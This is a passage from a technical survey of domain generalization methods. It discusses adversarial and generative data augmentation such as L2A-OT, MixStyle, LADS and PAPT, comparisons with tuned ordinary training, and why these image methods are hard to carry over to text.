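| AdvST | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| Lyapunov-guided training | 69.5% | 54.4% |

Switching from free pixel changes to adjustable edits again makes a larger difference than switching to a new optimiser. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained 85.7% with ERM on PACS, but they trained on three styles at once and used a larger network, so none of these figures is comparable with theirs.

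Lehner and colleagues perturb 3D points measured by laser scanners on cars, using knowledge of the sensor to keep the labels correct. Adversarial perturbations can deform an object, but they can move each point only along the line from the scanner, and neighbouring points must move together so that surfaces stay smooth. The same small set of deformations applies to the whole dataset, so they can't be tailored to one example. This approach suits shifts such as damaged or unusual cars, but someone must know which deformations are plausible.

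*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that this kind of augmentation cannot cover an arbitrary style far from the source. Its successor, *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), searches among the images that a pretrained text-to-image model can produce. It uses the classifier's loss to steer the image model towards difficult pictures of a named class, such as a dog.

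Xu and colleagues warn that raising the classifier's loss without other limits can produce images full of artefacts or distorted textures. To prevent this, they first generate a fixed, varied set of reference images for each class, then train the image model to reproduce them while also raising the loss. The references serve the same purpose as the feature penalty in the 2018 method, and they don't depend on the current classifier. Xu and colleagues report better results than earlier single-source methods. However, the image model was trained on a large collection of captioned pictures that probably includes sketches, cartoons and paintings, so those styles may be missing from the classifier's source data but not new to the system as a whole.

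## An image generator trained to leave its source domains

Gradient ascent searches for a harder version of each image separately. *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to produce one for any image. The method, L2A-OT ("learning to augment by optimal transport"), needs several source domains and generates new ones that differ from them.

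The generator G takes an image and a domain number. If the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons, numbers 1 to 3 stand for those styles and numbers 4 to 6 stand for three domains that do not exist yet. Given a photograph and the number 5, G produces a version of the photograph in domain 5. The training objective alone determines what domain 5 looks like.

### Four losses

At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of images X_k from every source domain k, with labels Y_k, and assigns it an invented domain k̃. It then computes four quantities, where d is a distance between batches and Ŷ is a classifier trained beforehand:

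- Novelty = d( G(X_k, k̃), X_k )
- Diversity = d( X_k̃₁, X_k̃₂ ), for batches from two different invented domains
- Cycle = ‖ G( G(X_k, k̃), k ) − X_k ‖₁
- Label = cross-entropy between Ŷ( G(X_k, k̃) ) and Y_k

The cycle loss sends each invented image back through the generator with its original domain number and compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel. The full objective is

min over G of [ −λ_D (Novelty + Diversity) + λ_C · Cycle + λ_L · Label ]

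Zhou and colleagues fixed λ_L at 1 and tried values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for λ_D and 10 and 20 for λ_C. They chose among these using held-out images from the source domains, so they did not use the test domain for tuning.

The final classifier trains alongside the generator. Half its loss comes from real images and half from generated ones, which keep their original labels. The generator's objective does not include this classifier's loss, so L2A-OT trains the generator to produce new images, but not specifically ones that the current classifier gets wrong.

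Each term closes off a different shortcut:

| Missing term | What the generator could then do |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Stay close to the originals, with just enough variation to separate the invented domains |
| Diversity | Make all the invented domains the same |
| Cycle | Replace every 3 with one and the same picture of a 3 |
| Label | Turn every 3 into an 8 and every 8 into a 3, then swap them back on the return trip |

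The experiments test only part of this table. When Zhou and colleagues removed the cycle and label losses together, the digits disappeared from the generated images, and average accuracy on unseen digit domains fell from 78.1% to 73.9%. Ordinary training (ERM) reached 73.7%, so training on images with no recognisable digit did no harm on average. Accuracy is therefore a poor check on whether generated images match their labels. The diversity loss accounted for about one percentage point of the method's gain, and the novelty loss apparently accounted for the rest.

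Zhou and colleagues want domains unlike any of the sources, but their novelty loss compares a generated batch only with the batch it came from. A generator that turned photographs into cartoons would do well on this loss even if cartoons were already a source domain. In their plots of the digit data, however, the generated domains form clusters away from all the sources.

### Why optimal transport

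The distance d builds on the Wasserstein distance and compares batches of images. It matches images between the batches and measures how far apart two matched images are by the cosine distance between their features. This is 0 if the features point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The features come from a fixed network trained to distinguish the source domains.

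Suppose a batch has two source images and two generated ones, with these costs:

| | Source image 1 | Source image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Generated image 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Matching 1 with 1 and 2 with 2 gives an average cost of 0.3, while the other pairing gives 0.85, so the transport cost W is 0.3. For larger batches, the researchers use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which quickly finds an approximate plan by letting each image match partly with several others.

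Two batches from the same domain also differ a little, because they contain different images. The final distance subtracts this background difference:

d(a, b) = 2 E[W(X_a, X_b)] − E[W(X_a, X_a′)] − E[W(X_b, X_b′)]

where X_a and X_a′ are separate batches from domain a, and likewise for b. If two source batches are typically 0.1 apart and two generated batches 0.2 apart, the example gives 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3.

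Zhou and colleagues avoid f-divergences such as KL because these divide by probabilities that may be close to zero. Suppose an invented domain puts half its probability on images to which the source gives a probability of 10⁻³. Those images contribute 0.5 × log(0.5/10⁻³), or about 3.1, to the KL divergence. If the source probability is 10⁻⁹, they contribute about 10, and a batch of a few dozen images is too small to distinguish the two cases. Maximising the divergence, unlike minimising it, pushes training towards these large, unreliable values.

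Outside the support of the source data, the KL divergence is infinite for both a slightly recoloured photograph and pure noise, so it can't measure how far the generator has moved from the source data. The transport distance can differ between the two, and it is at most 4 because cosine distance is at most 2. But it depends on the network that supplies the features. If every source domain shows objects upright, a network can learn to separate those domains without detecting rotation, so turning the images upside down may increase the distance only slightly.

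### Results on held-out domains

Zhou and colleagues held out one domain at a time in each of three collections. Digits-DG combines MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and SYN. The table compares average accuracy with that of CrossGrad, an earlier method that perturbs images using gradients from a domain classifier.

| Collection | ERM | CrossGrad | L2A-OT | Gain over ERM in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits-DG | 73.7% | 75.8% | 78.1% | 4.4 |
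| PACS | 79.5% | 80.7% | 82.8% | 3.3 |
| OfficeHome | 64.7% | 64.4% | 65.6% | 0.9 |

The gains were largest where the held-out domain differed most in style. On PACS, accuracy rose from 77.0% to 83.3% on paintings but only from 96.0% to 96.2% on photographs. The researchers attribute the small gain on OfficeHome to the dataset's larger size and milder shifts between domains.

One experiment replaced L2A-OT's generator with StarGAN, which translates images between the known source domains, to test whether new domains mattered or just more images. Accuracy on Digits-DG was 73.8%, almost the same as with ERM. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because StarGAN's other losses also differ from L2A-OT's, but it suggests that turning MNIST digits into more SVHN-style digits adds little when SVHN is already in the training data.

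Another experiment shows how much the method still depends on its sources. With MNIST-M as the unseen domain and the amount of training data held constant, L2A-OT reached 49.7% accuracy when trained on SVHN and SYN, compared with 45.2% for ERM. Adding MNIST, which supplies MNIST-M's digits, as a third source raised L2A-OT to 62.5% and ERM to 57.1%. This closely related real domain therefore raised accuracy by about 12 points, while L2A-OT's generated domains raised it by about 5.

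### The limits of the label check

The label loss uses a classifier that was trained on the source domains and stays fixed while the generator trains. This classifier can fail in two ways. The first is to predict the original label for an image that no longer fits it. If the classifier recognises giraffes partly by yellow grass, the generator can distort the animal, keep the grass and still have a low label loss. The cycle loss makes this harder because the generator must be able to recover the original animal, but that loss doesn't require the generated image to be recognisable to a person.

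The other failure is rejecting an image whose label is still correct. ERM trained on the other three digit collections classified 58.8% of MNIST-M correctly. If the generator produced images just like MNIST-M, a similar classifier would reject about 41 in every 100, and the label loss would push the generator away from those images, even though a new classifier would have the most to learn from them.

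The label loss is a penalty, so a gain in distance can outweigh it, but only if the gain is large. If the classifier's probability for the right label drops from 0.9 to 0.05, the loss rises from 0.1 to 3.0. With λ_D and λ_L both at 1, a single distance term, which can be at most 4, would have to grow by 2.9 to offset this. The generator is therefore mostly limited to images for which the old classifier still gives the expected answer.

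L2A-OT still raised accuracy on MNIST-M from 58.8% to 63.9%, probably because seeing each digit on many backgrounds teaches the classifier not to rely on the background. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as "feature removal", which teaches a classifier to ignore whatever the augmentation changes. On this view, an augmented image can help without being hard, as long as it varies something the classifier should not rely on.

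The L2A-OT objective does not require generated images to be realistic. StarGAN includes a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards plausible pictures, but L2A-OT leaves this network out. On digits, its generator mostly changed backgrounds, textures and font colours, and on PACS it changed contrast and colour, which are much smaller changes than turning photographs into sketches.

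Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the invented domains do not look drastically different from one another, but argue that they differ clearly in a network's features. That argument needs caution, because Engstrom and colleagues' experiments show that distance in features can be very different from how much the content visibly changes.

### Mixing known styles

Three of the four L2A-OT researchers soon got a slightly better result without an image generator. *Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel in an image network's early layers capture much of an image's style. MixStyle blends these two numbers between two training images and leaves the rest of the first image's features unchanged.

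Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for a photograph, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 for a painting. Averaging these statistics with weights of 75% for the photograph and 25% for the painting gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A value of 3 in the photograph is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 4.5. The blended style lies between the two source domains.

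On PACS, with the same network as L2A-OT, MixStyle reached 83.7% accuracy when it paired images from different domains and 82.8% when it paired them at random. L2A-OT also reached 82.8%, but needed much more memory and training time. The longer paper *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (2021) reports that random pairing did slightly better on every OfficeHome domain, perhaps because each domain already contains several styles. The choice of layer matters a great deal, and accuracy with random pairing fell from 82.8% to 75.6% when Zhou and colleagues also mixed the last block, which carries label information.

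*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Classifiers via Generative Interpolation* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with whole generators. It trains an image generator on one source domain, fine-tunes copies on the others, and averages the copies' parameters. Images from the averaged generators raised accuracy on PACS from 79.05% to 83.24%. In a separate test with a baseline of 46.8%, images from one generator trained on all the sources added only one point, and averaging generators added another two. The small gain from the single generator agrees with the StarGAN result.

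These experiments support training on styles that the dataset lacks, but they don't support pushing those styles as far from the sources as possible, because styles between the known ones did just as well on PACS. The PACS result may not hold for every dataset. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 34.0% for MixStyle and 44.0% for ERM on DomainNet, whose six domains include clip art, paintings and quick drawings.

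*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* reports nearly the same drop, from 43.8% to 34.0%, on the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita, and suggests that mixing styles cannot help with changes of viewpoint and background. However, other papers report 46% to 49% for ERM on TerraIncognita, so these figures are probably from DomainNet. If so, MixStyle failed on a dataset whose domains differ mainly in style, and the paper's explanation doesn't fit.

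### The challenge from tuned ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not compare L2A-OT with tuned ERM, but their ERM scores of 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on OfficeHome are both higher than L2A-OT's. They used ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18 that Zhou and colleagues used, so the difference in scores doesn't establish that ERM is the better method. It does show that using a larger network and tuning it well can matter as much as inventing domains.

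Averaged over all seven datasets, ERM scored 67.0% and the best specialised method scored 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried choosing settings with a held-out source domain and with data from the test domain. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Using test-domain data raised ERM's score to 68.9%, a larger gain than any change of method produced, so they ask every paper to specify how it selects a model.

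Their version of ERM already augments photographs and drawings by randomly cropping and flipping them, varying their colours, and turning one in ten grey. L2A-OT's generator also mainly changed colour and contrast on PACS, so some of its advantage might disappear against this baseline. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) removes these default edits before comparing augmentation methods, so that the edits do not hide each method's effect.

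Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that their result "does not refute prior work", since other methods might also improve with a larger network and better tuning. They also raise the more basic objection that anyone who needs to classify cartoons can simply collect and label a few. Inventing domains makes more sense where nobody can collect the data in advance.

### Replies to the challenge

Some later methods do report higher scores than ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS scores of 83.8% for ERM, 85.5% for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM. Fishr makes the gradients of different domains vary in similar ways, while SAGM favours solutions where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM had reached 85.7%. Fishr is no better than that, and SAGM's lead of 0.7 points is smaller than its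 reported uncertainty of 1.2.

Baseline scores can rise or fall when the methods are rerun. When *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran two methods on TerraIncognita, ERM rose from a published 46.1% to 49.0%, while IB-ERM, a modified form of ERM, fell from a published 56.4% to 50.3%. This cut IB-ERM's lead from 10.3 points to 1.3. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) claims gains over ERM on all the real datasets in the benchmark, but it chose its models using data from the test domain.

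Generated images can do more than enlarge the training set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) learns a model of how images change between domains and requires the classifier to give the same output before and after the change. On the coloured digits, this beat plain augmentation with the same model by more than 20 points. L2A-OT uses its images only as extra training data, so it may benefit less from them than it could. However, the coloured digits are an easy case because the source domains already show which property varies.

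*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that under concept shift, where the correct label for the same input depends on the domain, a classifier that receives information about the domain can do better than ERM on the pooled source data. This result does not support L2A-OT, which assumes that an image keeps its label in every invented domain.

### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

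*Dealing with the Evil Twins* (Cho and Chunara, 2025) compares learned augmentation with edits drawn at random from a list. Each model trains on one source domain (photographs for PACS, MNIST for digits), so the scores are lower than L2A-OT's.

| Method | PACS average | Digits average |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 50.9% | 54.6% |
| M-ADA | 51.0% | 59.5% |
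| Random edits | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| MetaCNN, the best earlier method in the comparison | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Random edits with weight averaging | 58.4% | 78.9% |

Plain random edits did much better than the two adversarial methods on digits and slightly worse on PACS. Cho and Chunara suggest that random edits underperform because training on one can undo what the network learned from another. In a test on MNIST, a network trained on rotated digits classified 98.7% of them correctly. After further training on digits at an angle 90 degrees away, its accuracy on the first set fell to 25.2%. To counter this, Cho and Chunara average the 80% of parameters that changed most with their values in an earlier copy of the network. With this change, random edits matched or slightly beat the best learned method, without a generator or a search for difficult images.

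In broader comparisons, ERM is still hard to beat. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative training objective did significantly better than ERM overall. ERM++ came closest, but its 0.8-point gain could be due to chance.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input. They describe the gains from specialised methods as marginal, but their tables show more mixed results. In diagnosing motor faults from sound and vibration, the best method scored 78.2% against 69.9% for ERM, but a method that had done well at recognising actions in video came last.

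On sentiment analysis, the only task that includes text, the best method scored 66.6% and ERM scored 65.6%, while a model trained on the target domain reached 75.2%. None of the methods compared generates new domains, so these results provide little evidence about whether doing so would help with text.

*Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026) trained models on computer-generated driving scenes redrawn in the styles of other images, then tested them on real street scenes. Using more styles helped more than making extra copies in a few styles, and a varied set of artistic styles worked better than styles chosen to match real driving footage.

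## New image domains taken from real styles and written descriptions

L2A-OT can only generate new domains from its source images. Other methods take the new domain from outside the training set, using photographs of unrelated things, a written description, or an image model trained on captioned pictures.

### Street scenes in the style of sharks and tennis balls

GTA is a dataset of 24,966 street scenes from a computer game, with a label for every pixel. Networks trained on it do poorly on real streets. In *Domain Randomization and Pyramid Consistency* (2019), which Michel cites, Yue, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve their performance without training on real street scenes.

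Domain randomisation varies the look of simulated scenes so widely that a real scene should seem like another variation. Earlier versions changed the textures, lights and camera positions inside the simulator. Yue and colleagues instead picked random object categories from ImageNet, such as great white sharks, ambulances and tennis balls, and used an image-translation network to give every game scene the look of each category's photographs. With 15 styles, the training set became 16 times as large, and all 16 versions of a scene kept the same labels. The translation left most of the content intact, but they considered it more likely to make the labels wrong than simple colour changes.

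A network could still learn each style separately and fail on a new one. To discourage this, Yue and colleagues added a consistency loss, which penalises the network when its internal activations differ across styles of the same scene:

Σₙ Σₖ Σₗ λₗ ‖ P̄ₙₗ − Pₙₖₗ ‖₁

Here Pₙₖₗ is a summary of layer l's activations for scene n in style k, P̄ₙₗ is its average over all the styles, and λₗ is the layer's weight. If one number in the summary is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in three styles, its average is 0.5 and it adds 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 to the loss before weighting. The summary averages the activations over the whole image and over each quarter, sixteenth and sixty-fourth of it. Comparing the activations point by point worked badly, probably because it didn't allow for small differences. A related loss compares a crop, enlarged to full size, with the same part of the full image, because cameras also differ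 in how large they make things look.

The tests used three collections of real scenes: Cityscapes (European cities), BDDS (dashcam video) and Mapillary (streets around the world). The scores are again mean intersection over union.

| Training | Cityscapes | BDDS | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA only | 29.8 | 24.6 | 26.6 |
| GTA in 16 versions | 34.6 | 30.1 | 31.6 |
| The same, with both consistency losses | 36.1 | 31.6 | 32.3 |

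Most of the gain came from the styles. With the larger ResNet-101 network, the full method raised the average across the three collections from 29.9 to 39.8.

The method used some real street scenes to select models, though not to train them. To choose a model for Cityscapes, for example, the researchers scored candidates on 500 images from another real collection. Choosing with Cityscapes images instead raised the score from 36.1 to 38.6. This gain is larger than the one from the consistency losses, which supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's demand that every paper specify how it selects a model.

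### Adding outside data in order to interpolate

Yue and colleagues expect that a network trained on enough styles will "interpolate" to real streets, whereas they describe domain adaptation as extrapolating from one source domain to one target. Michel calls guessing at an unseen domain extrapolation. The two usages describe different steps, although they seem opposed. Choosing the styles is extrapolation in Michel's sense, because it is a guess about what the source data lacks. Once the restyled scenes are in the training set, the network only has to handle looks that lie between them.

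Suppose colour saturation runs from 70 to 90 in the game and from 40 to 60 on real streets. A network trained only on the game has to extrapolate to real streets. If the restyled scenes run from 10 to 95, real streets fall within the training range, but the network is interpolating only in appearance. The restyled scenes still have the game's buildings, traffic and camera angles, and reweighting them can't produce a photograph of a European street. By the support test, Cityscapes is therefore still outside the training data.

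If the network interpolates, the styles need to surround the target but don't have to resemble it. Yue and colleagues' comparison of style sets is consistent with this. Without the consistency losses, random styles scored 34.6 on Cityscapes, styles from street-related categories such as cars and roads scored 34.8, and real driving scenes in various weather scored 34.5. They conclude that "how many domains" matters more than which ones. Plain colour changes, which use no outside images, scored 33.6 and so achieved more than three quarters of the styles' gain over training on GTA alone.

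Scores stopped rising by about 15 styles. Yue and colleagues suggest that these may already cover the gap in appearance, or that many copies of the same scene may make training harder. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* makes the first explanation less likely, since drawing from 10,000 paintings worked better than drawing from 15. Paintings raised the average score of a small network from 23.1 to 32.5, and whether their textures were simple or complex made almost no difference. Here too, much of the gain came from colour changes, which raised a larger network's score from 31.5 to 37.9. Adding the painted styles brought it to 40.7.

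The survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) objects to using real photographs as styles. It argues that they give a method a significant advantage over those limited to simulated data, and that using them "circumvents the real problem of domain generalization". The objection is fair as a point about comparing methods, but the results for paintings and colour changes suggest that realism contributes little to the gain. The networks trained only on GTA had also started from ImageNet weights, so they too had learned from real photographs.

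### A description in place of images

A car maker may have no pictures of snowy road signs but still know that it will snow. Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains*, present LADS, a method that turns such knowledge into training data. The user describes the training domain in words, such as "a photo of a puffin", and then the expected domain, such as "a painting of a puffin".

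LADS relies on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns both images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and gives similar embeddings to an image and a text that match. LADS never draws a painting. It trains a small network f to move the embedding of each photograph to where the embedding of a painting should be. For an image embedding I and text embeddings T, the first loss is

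1 − cos( f(I) − I, T(painting of a puffin) − T(photo of a puffin) )

This loss is zero when the image moves in the same direction as the text. Suppose the text moves along the second of two axes, and the image moves by 0.3 along the first and 0.4 along the second. The cosine is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the loss is 0.2. A move ten times as long in the same direction would have the same loss, so this loss alone does not keep the image recognizable as a puffin. A second loss therefore requires CLIP to match the new embedding to the word "puffin". Finally, a linear classifier trains on the original and the moved embeddings together.

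A linear classifier trained only on photographs of 200 bird species correctly labelled 64.3% of paintings of the same species. LADS raised this to 66.2% without losing accuracy on photographs. The gain was larger on Waterbirds, where every land bird in training appears in front of a forest and every water bird in front of water. On test images with swapped backgrounds, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 71.8%.

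Dunlap and colleagues also tried misleading descriptions on Waterbirds. The pair "threaten old seminar" and "thank stable student" lowered accuracy to 56.2%, so the wording matters. But describing the two backgrounds as a disco and the Supreme Court still raised accuracy to 67.8%, which was more than half the gain from the correct description. The plain classifier's result varied by several points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The description may only need to suggest that the place changes while the bird stays the same.

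The researchers checked the labels by finding the real test image closest to each embedding in a sample of the training data. For bird photographs, the closest image showed the right species 73% of the time. For the LADS training data, which mixes original and moved embeddings, the figure was 55%, so many of the moved embeddings probably resembled another species. Wrong labels reduced accuracy, which fell to 53.7% on paintings without the second loss, far below that of the plain classifier.

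On coloured digits, LADS raised average accuracy across the old and new colourings from 69.5% to 87.9%, even though the labels were poor. Dunlap and colleagues left out the second loss because CLIP does not recognise such digits well, and the share of closest images showing the right digit fell from 96% to 55%. As with L2A-OT's unrecognisable digits, better accuracy does not prove that the new examples are labelled correctly.

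### Two hundred domains from a language model

LADS needs a person to anticipate the new domain. In *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-3.5 for 200 kinds of image. The list includes clip art, stained glass, tarot cards, emoji, Moai statues and carved pumpkins.

They used the list to correct classifiers based on named concepts. Such a classifier measures how well an image matches phrases like "red colour" and "round shape", then multiplies the matches by a matrix of weights W to get a score for each class. Colour is a good sign of an apple in photographs but useless in pencil sketches. For each listed domain and each class, the method uses CLIP's text embeddings to estimate how the concept matches would change, for example between "a photo of an apple" and "a sketch of an apple". It then adds a loss equal to the average of |W s|, where s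 is the vector of these changes.

Suppose the change to a sketch lowers the match with "red colour" by 0.3 and with "round shape" by 0.02. If these concepts have weights of 2 and 3 in the apple score, the score falls by 0.66. Reducing the weight on colour to 0.2 cuts the fall to 0.12. Training thus shifts weight to concepts whose match changes little between domains, and it does so without generating any images. After training on DomainNet, human judges rated 82% of the most heavily weighted concepts as valid across domains, compared with 64% before.

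Zeng and colleagues also removed the descriptions that matched each test domain, to see whether the remaining descriptions would help on their own. The table gives accuracy on the new domain after training on photographs.

| New domain | No list | List without matching descriptions | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird paintings | 56.2% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Clip-art animals | 84.2% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
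| Animal sculptures | 74.6% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| 3D models of vehicles | 63.2% | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The reduced list kept roughly 40% to 60% of the gain. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could help with unlisted domains. The test is less strict than it looks, because they removed entries by keyword. For sculptures, the keywords were "sculpture", "3D" and "statue", so "stone carving", "crystal carving" and "totem pole" stayed on the list. The result shows that a list can help without naming the exact domain, but not that it can help with a domain unlike anything on it.

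Longer lists of descriptions helped, but most of the benefit came from the first 20, and 100 did nearly as well as 200. Almost all of the descriptions concern a picture's medium or artistic style, and few would prepare a classifier for images from a different camera or an unfamiliar country.

### Drawing the described domains

A text-to-image model can turn written descriptions of new domains into training images. In *Beyond Finite Data* (2024), a language model lists plausible new domains for each class and writes prompts for them, and an image model generates images from the prompts. The classifier can train on these images alone or together with the original data. Researchers have since applied the same two steps to text, first naming new domains and then generating examples from them.

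For street scenes, the generated image also has to keep every car and kerb in place, or the pixel labels will be wrong. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) gives the image model a prompt such as "nighttime foggy city street scene" together with the edges or object positions from a source image. It then blends the features of the original and generated versions, again going outside the data and interpolating back. *IELDG* (2025) adds 5,000 images generated by a model based on Stable Diffusion to a training set of simulated scenes, and measures how well the generated images match their label maps.

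*Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* describes DIDEX, which uses an image model to translate the game scenes into realistic ones and then adapts the network to these as if they were the target domain. *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* lists an average score of 47.5 for DIDEX and 41.4 for the painted styles. The training procedures differed, so the generated images may not account for the whole difference.

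Some styles are hard to put into words, so PAPT, the method in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, learns parts of the prompt as lists of numbers. It first learns one list for each class from the source images. It then learns styles one at a time, adding each to a memory bank that starts with named styles such as watercolour and oil painting. One loss encourages each new style to differ from those in the bank, and a second keeps the picture recognisable as its class. PAPT looks for new styles rather than styles that the current classifier handles poorly.

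The published loss for new styles does not quite match this description, because minimising it does not push a picture away from every known style. The loss compares a picture with the N styles in the bank, gives each style a probability pᵢ so that the probabilities sum to one, and is defined as Σ log pᵢ. With three styles, equal probabilities give −3.3, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give −9.2, so minimising the loss favours a picture that clearly belongs to one known style over one that resembles all three equally. The program may use a different formula.

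The step-by-step results on PACS show where the gains come from. Each column names the training domain and gives the accuracy on the other three.

| Training data | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 34.0% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| Plus generated images for "a photo of a [class]" | 40.2% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 58.8% |
| With learned classes and named styles | 55.6% | 68.9% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
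| With one learned style as well | 58.7% | 69.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| With several learned styles | 62.1% | 69.8% | 78.6% | 80.3% | 72.7% |

Three quarters of the total gain came before PAPT had learned any style. The largest jump was for the classifier trained on sketches, whose accuracy rose from 27.5% to 66.9% when it also trained on generated photographs. But photographs are one of its three test domains, so the image model supplied a domain that the experiment was supposed to withhold. The named styles, watercolour and oil painting, are similarly close to PACS's art domain.

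PAPT's lead over the best earlier method in the comparison, which averaged 71.1%, also comes from sketches. With sketches as the source, PAPT was ahead by 17.4 points, but over the other three sources it averaged 70.2%, against 73.9% for the earlier method. The learned styles add 6.4 points to the average in the table, which is good evidence that they are useful but weaker evidence that PAPT can reach domains the image model hasn't learned.

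### What the outside model already knows

In methods based on CLIP, a domain that is new to the classifier may be familiar to CLIP. A simple check is to have CLIP do the task alone, by choosing the class name that best matches each image. The table compares CLIP alone with the trained classifiers on the new domains. The first three rows are from Dunlap and colleagues and the others are from Zeng and colleagues.

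| New domain | Trained classifier | With descriptions | CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird paintings | 64.3% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| Photographed house numbers, after training on MNIST | 49.6% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| Other OfficeHome styles, after training on clip art | 86.0% | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| Clip-art animals | 84.2% | 87.7% | 90.3% |
| Animal sculptures | 74.6% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| 3D models of vehicles | 63.2% | 68.0% | 66.3% |

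In four of the six cases, CLIP alone did better on the new domain than the classifier with descriptions. Training on one domain had made the classifier worse than CLIP, the model it was built on, at the other domains, and the descriptions recovered only part of the loss. At least in those four cases, I would therefore say the descriptions helped preserve CLIP's knowledge rather than extrapolate from the training domain. Using them can still be worthwhile, because the trained classifiers are usually better than CLIP on their own domain. On ordinary animal photographs, for example, Zeng and colleagues' classifier scored 98.1% and CLIP alone scored 91.3%.

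The house numbers come closest to a domain that the outside model cannot recognise. CLIP could tell whether a digit came from MNIST or from a house number only about 20% of the time, and LADS gained just 2.4 points. Dunlap and colleagues advise against using LADS when CLIP is very poor at recognising the domains or the classes. Zeng and colleagues give a similar warning about specialised fields such as medicine. A stricter experiment would train the outside model without any paintings, then use it to help a classifier handle paintings. Neither team did this, and it would be expensive.

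LADS also requires a shift that someone can describe in words. Dunlap and colleagues doubt that it would apply to many natural shifts, including some in WILDS, where images may differ between places or instruments in ways nobody has described.

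## Moving a labelled text into another domain

An image network can repaint a computer-game street in the style of a watercolour while leaving every car where it was, so the labels usually still fit. The equivalent for text would turn a labelled film review into a car review that the same label still fits. If this worked, a classifier could learn to label car reviews by training on converted film reviews.

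### Why the image methods do not carry over

Gradient ascent on an image slightly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, so a program can calculate a direction for words too. But most lists of numbers are not the embedding of any word. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, with "moving" at (0.2, 0.4), "touching" at (0.3, 0.5) and "boring" at (0.9, 0.4). If the loss rises fastest along the first number, a step of 0.3 from "moving" ends at (0.5, 0.4), which does not match any word.

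A classifier can train on that point anyway, as it does under FreeLB, but nobody can read the result or check its label. The other option is to jump to a real word. Michel does this in his work on attacks against translation systems, replacing the word wᵢ with the word ŵ that maximises

(ŵ − wᵢ) · ∇L

where w stands for a word's embedding and ∇L is the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to wᵢ. With a gradient of (1, 0), "touching" scores 0.1 and "boring" scores 0.7. The program therefore changes "a moving film" to "a boring film", and the positive label is now wrong. The formula also treats the loss as a straight line, an approximation that gets worse the further away the new word is.

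In the image methods, a penalty on distance is supposed to prevent such jumps. Text has no agreed measure of distance that could do the same. Michel points out that if nobody checks for meaning, "he's very friendly" counts as a valid small change to "he's very adversarial". Wang and colleagues add that photographs and sketches at least use the same range of pixel values, whereas two collections of text can have very different vocabularies. Their survey also cites a study of existing methods for perturbing text, in which many of the changed examples no longer matched their labels or human raters disagreed about them.

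Changing a text's domain adds a difficulty, because the label can depend on the domain. Turney's *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) gives the example of "unpredictable", which is a complaint about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot. His program scored phrases by how often web pages used them near "excellent" rather than near "poor", then averaged the scores over a review. It classified 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews. In a five-star review of *The Matrix*, the phrase "more evil" counted heavily against the film, although the reviewer was praising the villain. Turney suggests that a car with good parts is usually a good car, while a good film may be full of unpleasant events.

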